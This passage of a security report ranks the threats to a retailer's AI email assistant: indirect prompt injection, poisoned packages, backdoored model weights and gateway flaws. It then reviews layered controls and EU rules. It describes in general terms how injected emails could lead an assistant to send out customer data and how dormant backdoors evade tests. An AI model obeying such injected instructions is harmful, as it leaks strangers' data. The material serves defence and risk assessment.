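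The report counts 1,593 severe AI flaws, which are 48.9% of those with a severity score and 26.2% of all AI flaws. Its summary correctly describes nearly half of scored flaws as severe, but one passage wrongly gives that share as 26.2%. Severe flaws increased by 32% in 2025, slightly less than AI flaws as a whole, so these numbers do not show that the typical flaw is becoming more dangerous.

All of these counts overrepresent attacks that somebody notices. A stolen key may cause unexpected charges, but a dormant backdoor gives no such sign. If investigators uncover only one backdoor attack in 100, the chance that 100 attacks would leave no public record is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, though it is no evidence that they are common.

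### A method for ranking the risks

CISA gives US federal agencies a method for deciding which flaws to patch first. According to Inside Privacy, the agencies ask whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether success would give partial or total control. These questions are useful for software flaws, but they leave out how soon anyone would notice an attack and how much recovery would cost.

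A deployer can score every threat from 1 to 3 on four questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: who could attempt it? | Someone inside the network, or a supplier the company rarely uses | Someone who compromises a supplier of regular updates | Anyone on the internet |
| Access: what would success give them? | Influence over text, but no private data | Private data inside the company, or limited actions | Credentials, or a way to send private data out |
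| Detection: when would the company notice? | Almost at once | Within days | Perhaps never |
| Recovery: what would repair take? | Hours | Days | Some of the harm would be permanent |

Multiplying the four scores gives a priority between 1 and 81:

priority = exposure × access × detection × recovery

The scores only rank the threats. A threat that scores 54 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 27, and two people could reasonably disagree by a point on any question. The strength of the evidence is better used to break ties than included in the formula, because including it would lower the scores of threats that victims seldom notice.

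### The assistant with and without permission to send email

Suppose the retailer's assistant sends its own replies and can look up any order. In a second version, it only drafts replies, and an employee reads them before sending. The gateway is on an internal network in both versions.

| Threat | Sends its own replies | Writes drafts only |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 6 |
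| Poisoned gateway release | 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 | 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 |
| Backdoor in the downloaded weights | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Software flaw in the gateway | 1 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 1 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |

If the assistant has permission to send, prompt injection ranks first by a wide margin. Anyone can write to the support address, and a successful attack can send out a stranger's details, which nobody can recall. Without that permission, the attacker can usually do no more than spoil a draft, and the poisoned gateway becomes the main concern. The gateway's score is the same either way because malware in it steals credentials without involving the assistant. Prompt injection then ties with the backdoor at 6, but it ranks higher on evidence because researchers have made it work on live products.

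The lower score depends on employees reading the drafts. If they approve hundreds a day without reading them, the assistant can in effect send email again, and the score for prompt injection returns to 81. If the retailer instead let the assistant send replies, but only to the sender, and look up only the sender's orders, as suggested earlier, prompt injection would score 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 9.

If the retailer opened the gateway to the internet, exposure to software flaws would rise from 1 to 3 and the score from 18 to 54. Gateway flaws would then rank second for the assistant that sends its own replies and first for the one that only writes drafts.

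## What protects a deployment, and what do the rules require?

The best protection for a deployment is a series of controls that fail in different ways, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next. European law requires few of these controls from a company like the retailer in the running example. The law's security duties fall mainly on the makers of software products and high-risk AI systems, and most do not apply until December 2027 or later.

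### Controlling what gets installed

The retailer should begin with an inventory of the assistant's parts: the model and any adapter, the inference server, the gateway, the outside providers, and every dependency with its exact version. The inventory should also record which credentials each part can read and who may switch it off. When news of a poisoned package breaks, staff can then quickly check whether they use it. Jones argues in *Cyber resilience reporting* that someone must be able to say "inside the hour" which machines run an affected product and who is responsible for fixing it. (His employer, Tanium, sells software that does this.) An inventory doesn't stop an attack by itself, and it can miss flaws like ShadowMQ, which spread through code that developers had copied between projects. Copied code does not appear in a list of packages.

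The next control is an internal mirror, a private store of approved packages from which all the company's machines install. A build cannot then fetch a version that appeared on PyPI ten minutes ago. A mirror would also have protected users from the false "torchtriton" package, provided their installer had no access to PyPI. But someone has to approve each version, and the mirror passes on any malware that person misses. A mirror that copies the public registry without review is worse, because it may keep serving a poisoned package after the registry has removed it.

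Engineers should also pin every package, including indirect dependencies, to an exact version and record its checksum. The installer then rejects any file that does not match. The checksum is necessary because an attacker can move a version label to malicious code, as happened with Trivy. Dholakia similarly recommends that people who check LiteLLM's signatures identify the signing key by the hash of a particular code change, because a release tag is only as safe as the repository's protection rules. Recording a checksum does not help if the version is already malicious. A pinned package also keeps its known flaws until somebody updates it.

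### Limiting what malicious code can do

Some malicious code will get through, so the remaining controls limit what it can steal or change.

Credentials that expire within an hour protect against attackers who are slow to use them. In October, the LiteLLM attacker took hours to start testing stolen AWS keys, by which time such credentials would have expired. Short expiry gives less protection against malware that can request new credentials. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious versions of the package that appeared on PyPI on 17 November. They copied stored credentials and also requested new ones from cloud services, though the researchers could not confirm that any service issued them. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder concluded that a build system able to request new access tokens "is itself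 a credential". The retailer therefore has to restrict which tokens a machine may request as well as how long they last.

Blocking outbound connections can keep stolen data from leaving. The Agent Framework malware sent all its collected data in one request to a public web service. A firewall that allowed the machine to contact only listed addresses would have blocked that request, unless the service was on the list. The retailer's lists could be short, since the gateway needs to reach its database and a few model providers, and the inference server may not need internet access. An attacker can still use an approved address. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service, and the October LiteLLM malware checked for further instructions in a file on GitHub, which many build machines have to reach. The assistant also has to send email, which can carry data out.

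Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task needs. The assistant should be able to look up only the sender's orders and reply only to the sender. The accounts behind it should be restricted too. The gateway's database login should not give access to the order database, and each program should have its own provider key with a spending limit, which caps the bill a thief can run up. CaMeL extends the idea to the flow of data between tools. None of this prevents harm that the permissions allow, such as a reply that gives the sender the wrong returns policy.

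The software should wait for an employee's approval before taking actions that cost money or can't be undone, such as issuing large refunds or messaging many customers, so that one hostile email can't cause a loss by itself. A tired employee may still approve a harmful action, and an attacker may be able to supply the approval, as the October LiteLLM attacker did with a stolen token. Approval is safer if the employee has to touch a physical security key, which malware on a server can't do.

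The retailer also needs logs of every message, tool call and reply, because a successful prompt injection may leave no other sign. The software should remove keys and passwords from each entry before saving it, so that nobody can steal them from the logs. Logs reveal an attack only afterwards, and an intruder may delete them, as the October attacker deleted LiteLLM's release records. The retailer can guard against deletion by sending copies to a separate system where the assistant's machines can add entries but not remove them.

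### A recovery plan that staff have tried

After a poisoned gateway release, the retailer's plan might run as follows:

1. Disconnect the affected machines without starting Python, which could run the malware again, and have staff answer the email.
2. Revoke every credential those machines could reach. Try each old one afterwards to confirm that it no longer works.
3. Review the cloud roles and tokens as well. After the Agent Framework attack, the security company StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued.
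4. Rebuild the machines from a clean base, using package versions and a copy of the model from before the attack.
5. Check the logs for leaked customer data, and tell the people affected and any authority that requires a report.

The test in step 2 would have caught LiteLLM's most expensive mistake, the exposed master key that nobody revoked.

Rehearsals reveal problems that don't show in a written plan, such as LiteLLM's need to wake the people with registry access. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of Copla, recommends practising an incident at a weekend and naming a person on call and a backup. A company that first heard of the October attack when PyPI blocked the package had less than three hours to replace its keys, which suggests a target for how quickly to do so.

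Recovery can't undo data theft, and if the saved copy of a model contains a backdoor, the restored model will contain it too.

### Waiting a week or patching today

A company that waits seven days before installing any new release gives others time to discover malware in it. It also leaves known flaws open for a week. The incidents of 2026 include examples of both effects:

| Event | Timing | Effect of a seven-day wait |
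|---|---|---|
| Poisoned LiteLLM release, March | PyPI quarantined it after about 40 minutes | The company avoids it |
| Poisoned LiteLLM release, October | The last registry removed it after 154 minutes | The company avoids it |
| Models with an attached trojan, November | On Hugging Face for up to 15 days; hostile template added three days before removal | The company may accept the file with the dormant trojan, but avoids the template that tells users to run it |
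| SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, April | First known attack 5 days and 7 hours after LiteLLM's advisory | If the wait starts with the advisory, the gateway is still open for about 41 hours after that attack |

The last result depends on when the wait begins. LiteLLM released the fix before the advisory, so a company that started counting at the release would have been vulnerable for less time, or perhaps not at all. A company that started counting at GitHub's global listing would have remained vulnerable for five and a half days after the first known attack.

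Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody else examines it and finds any malware before the wait ends. In October, three security companies quickly caught the Agent Framework malware. In March, however, the LiteLLM malware was discovered because of a programming error in it, and without that error it might have stayed up for longer.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to keep dependencies patched and to verify and test each new model version before approving it, but they don't recommend a specific delay before installing updates. Dholakia and Jaff planned a "cooldown period" for the packages LiteLLM itself uses, but didn't say how long it would last.

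A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. If a malicious release and an exploited flaw would do equal damage, waiting is the safer choice when:

p × s > q

Here p is the chance that the new release is malicious, s is the chance that someone discovers this during the wait, and q is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw during the wait. Three of LiteLLM's roughly 1,420 releases are known to have been malicious, which gives a p of about 0.2%. If a week is almost always enough to expose malware, the retailer should wait only when its chance of attack through the flaw that week is below 0.2%. That chance is probably far higher for a gateway that is open to the internet and has a flaw like the one in April, but it may well be lower for a gateway that only the retailer's own programs can reach. The 0.2% is only an illustration, because it comes from one unlucky project with many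 releases. Still, it suggests that closing the network makes it safer to wait, as well as blocking attackers.

The retailer could therefore have one procedure for routine updates and another for urgent fixes. For routine updates, it would install only versions that are at least seven days old, and only after testing them. LiteLLM publishes a release every 17 hours on average, so the retailer would be about ten releases behind, which matters little if none of the ten fixes a serious flaw.

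An update is urgent when an advisory describes a flaw in a version the retailer runs and an attacker could reach that flaw. Staff first cut off access to the flaw by disconnecting the gateway from the internet or turning off the affected feature. Jones points out that a supplier's warning may arrive before its fix, so this may be all they can do at first. Once the fix is out, they confirm the advisory through a second source and compare the new code with the old. They then run the new version briefly on an isolated machine without real credentials, and install it the same day if nothing looks wrong. They should not wait for the flaw to appear on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, because attackers can exploit a flaw before CISA lists it.

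The main weakness of this policy is that an attacker can disguise malware as an urgent fix. The October attacker controlled every LiteLLM repository and could have published a false advisory with the malicious release. Comparing the code might have exposed the added files, but staff in a hurry may skip that step, and a short trial won't reveal malware that waits before acting. The policy also fails when a supplier fixes a flaw without announcing it, because users who don't know about the fix have no reason to hurry. LiteLLM may now do this at first by releasing fixes through its private registry.

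### How well do these controls work?

The strongest evidence for using fixed versions is that they protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March. They probably also reduced malicious downloads in October, but no published figure shows by how much.

The controls LiteLLM added after March addressed the method used in that attack, so their failure to stop the October attack does not show that they were useless. The October attacker succeeded largely because an AI agent's token had an owner's permissions, which supports limiting each token to the permissions it needs, a practice known as least privilege.

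Many of the language-model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied listed package versions with known vulnerabilities. This suggests that many teams have a more basic problem than whether to wait one day or seven before updating. A team that never updates gets the disadvantages of waiting without most of the benefits.

The case for blocking outbound connections, requiring human approval and rehearsing recovery rests mostly on expert judgement. Paulsen recommends an internal mirror, build machines that the company deletes after each job, credentials that last less than an hour and a list of permitted connections. With these in place, he says, a malicious package has "very little to steal and nowhere to send it". That follows from how the 2026 malware worked, but he gives no measurements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that the effectiveness of AI security tools "can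 be hard to verify".

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical measures must, where appropriate, address data poisoning, "model poisoning" of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article does not mention software dependencies, although it requires resilience against outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities". It also does not name prompt injection, which could fit its description of inputs designed to make a model err.

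The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market under its own name. Stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An assistant that answers questions about parcels is probably not high-risk. If the retailer adapted it to decide which customers could buy on credit, it might become high-risk, and the retailer could become its provider.

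These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law, such as those in medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards were late.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may avoid the rules. A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

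The regulation also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, but not of general-purpose AI models. A provider may therefore need an agreement with the supplier of an open-weight model, but not with the maintainer of a free, open-source gateway. The exemption spares volunteers from signing contracts with companies they don't know, but it also covers the kind of component behind some of the clearest criminal damage so far.

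Even when Article 15 applies, providers will have to judge what level of security is "appropriate", because the article gives no figure. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research. Providers may have a simpler option for high-risk systems that also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, because systems that meet that law's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

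The AI Act already requires the retailer, like every deployer, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the retailer does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training the employees who approve the assistant's drafts to spot injected instructions would be a sensible way to do this.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines:

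- An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
- A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident.

Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that the reporting period starts when an initial assessment shows with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting the product. The law does not require weekend staff, so the period does not start while an out-of-hours message goes unnoticed. But if an employee sees a warning on Friday afternoon and leaves it until Monday, the report may be late. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, so a deployer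 should receive some warning.

The retailer is probably not a manufacturer under the Act, because it only runs its assistant for its own business. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, says that a software product is covered when users receive it and operate it on their side. If the retailer offered customers a shopping app that relied on the assistant, the app could be a product and the assistant could be part of it. Stand-alone cloud services are generally outside the Act, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so the companies that run the outside models behind the gateway may have no duty under it to report an incident. Data-protection law has separate reporting duties, which could apply to the retailer if its assistant leaked a customer's address.

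The rules are lighter for free open-source software. The Commission takes the view, which is not legally binding, that people who contribute code without controlling a project's releases are not responsible for it. It also considers that donations and optional paid support do not make a free program commercial. A company that publishes both a free and a paid version is a manufacturer for the paid one and an "open-source software steward" for the free one. Stewards must have a security policy and report vulnerabilities, but their reporting duty does not start until 11 December 2027.

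LiteLLM has a free version and an enterprise version, and the malware in the October attack affected only the free one. So if the Commission's interpretation is right, the company probably had no duty under this Act to report the attack. But a manufacturer that builds a free component into its own product must check the component with due care, and must report if attackers exploit a flaw in it to attack the product.

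Many companies may not know about these rules. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Open Source Security Foundation and the Linux Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells vulnerability scanners, so it has an interest in the result.

### Guidance without penalties

The October 2025 guidance from Australia and its partners is not binding, but it covers the three threats more fully than either European law. It lists poisoned data, model backdoors, vulnerable libraries, packages with misleading names, evasion attacks and prompt injection. It recommends keeping bills of materials for software and AI, maintaining a register of approved model versions, testing outside data in isolation, applying least privilege and having a response plan for the AI supply chain.

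Some of its advice on backdoors is optimistic. It suggests that unexpected results in performance tests can reveal a poisoned model, but attackers design backdoors so that ordinary tests show nothing unusual. It also recommends pruning and fine-tuning to reduce the risk. These methods have sometimes worked in experiments, but they do not guarantee that a backdoor has been removed.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a standard on it. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is also guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

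| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | Model backdoors and poisoning | Vulnerable or poisoned software | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but not yet in application | Named | Only as "system vulnerabilities" | Adversarial examples named; prompt injection not named |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Binding on manufacturers now, on stewards from December 2027 | Not named | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Not named |
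| Guidance by Australia and partners | Advice | Named | Named | Both kinds named |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Data poisoning named | Covered under supply-chain security | Both kinds covered |
| China's framework | Guidance | Data poisoning named | Flaws and backdoors in development tools named | Adversarial attacks named |

A deployer can make some of the voluntary advice binding by putting it in a contract. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this for security requirements, audit rights and the division of responsibilities, and says suppliers should report incidents as soon as they discover them. A reporting clause would be most useful to the retailer in its contracts with the companies that run its outside models, because the Cyber Resilience Act may not require them to report. The retailer can't get that promise from the volunteers who maintain its free packages,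 so it has to rely on its own mirror, inventory and logs for those.
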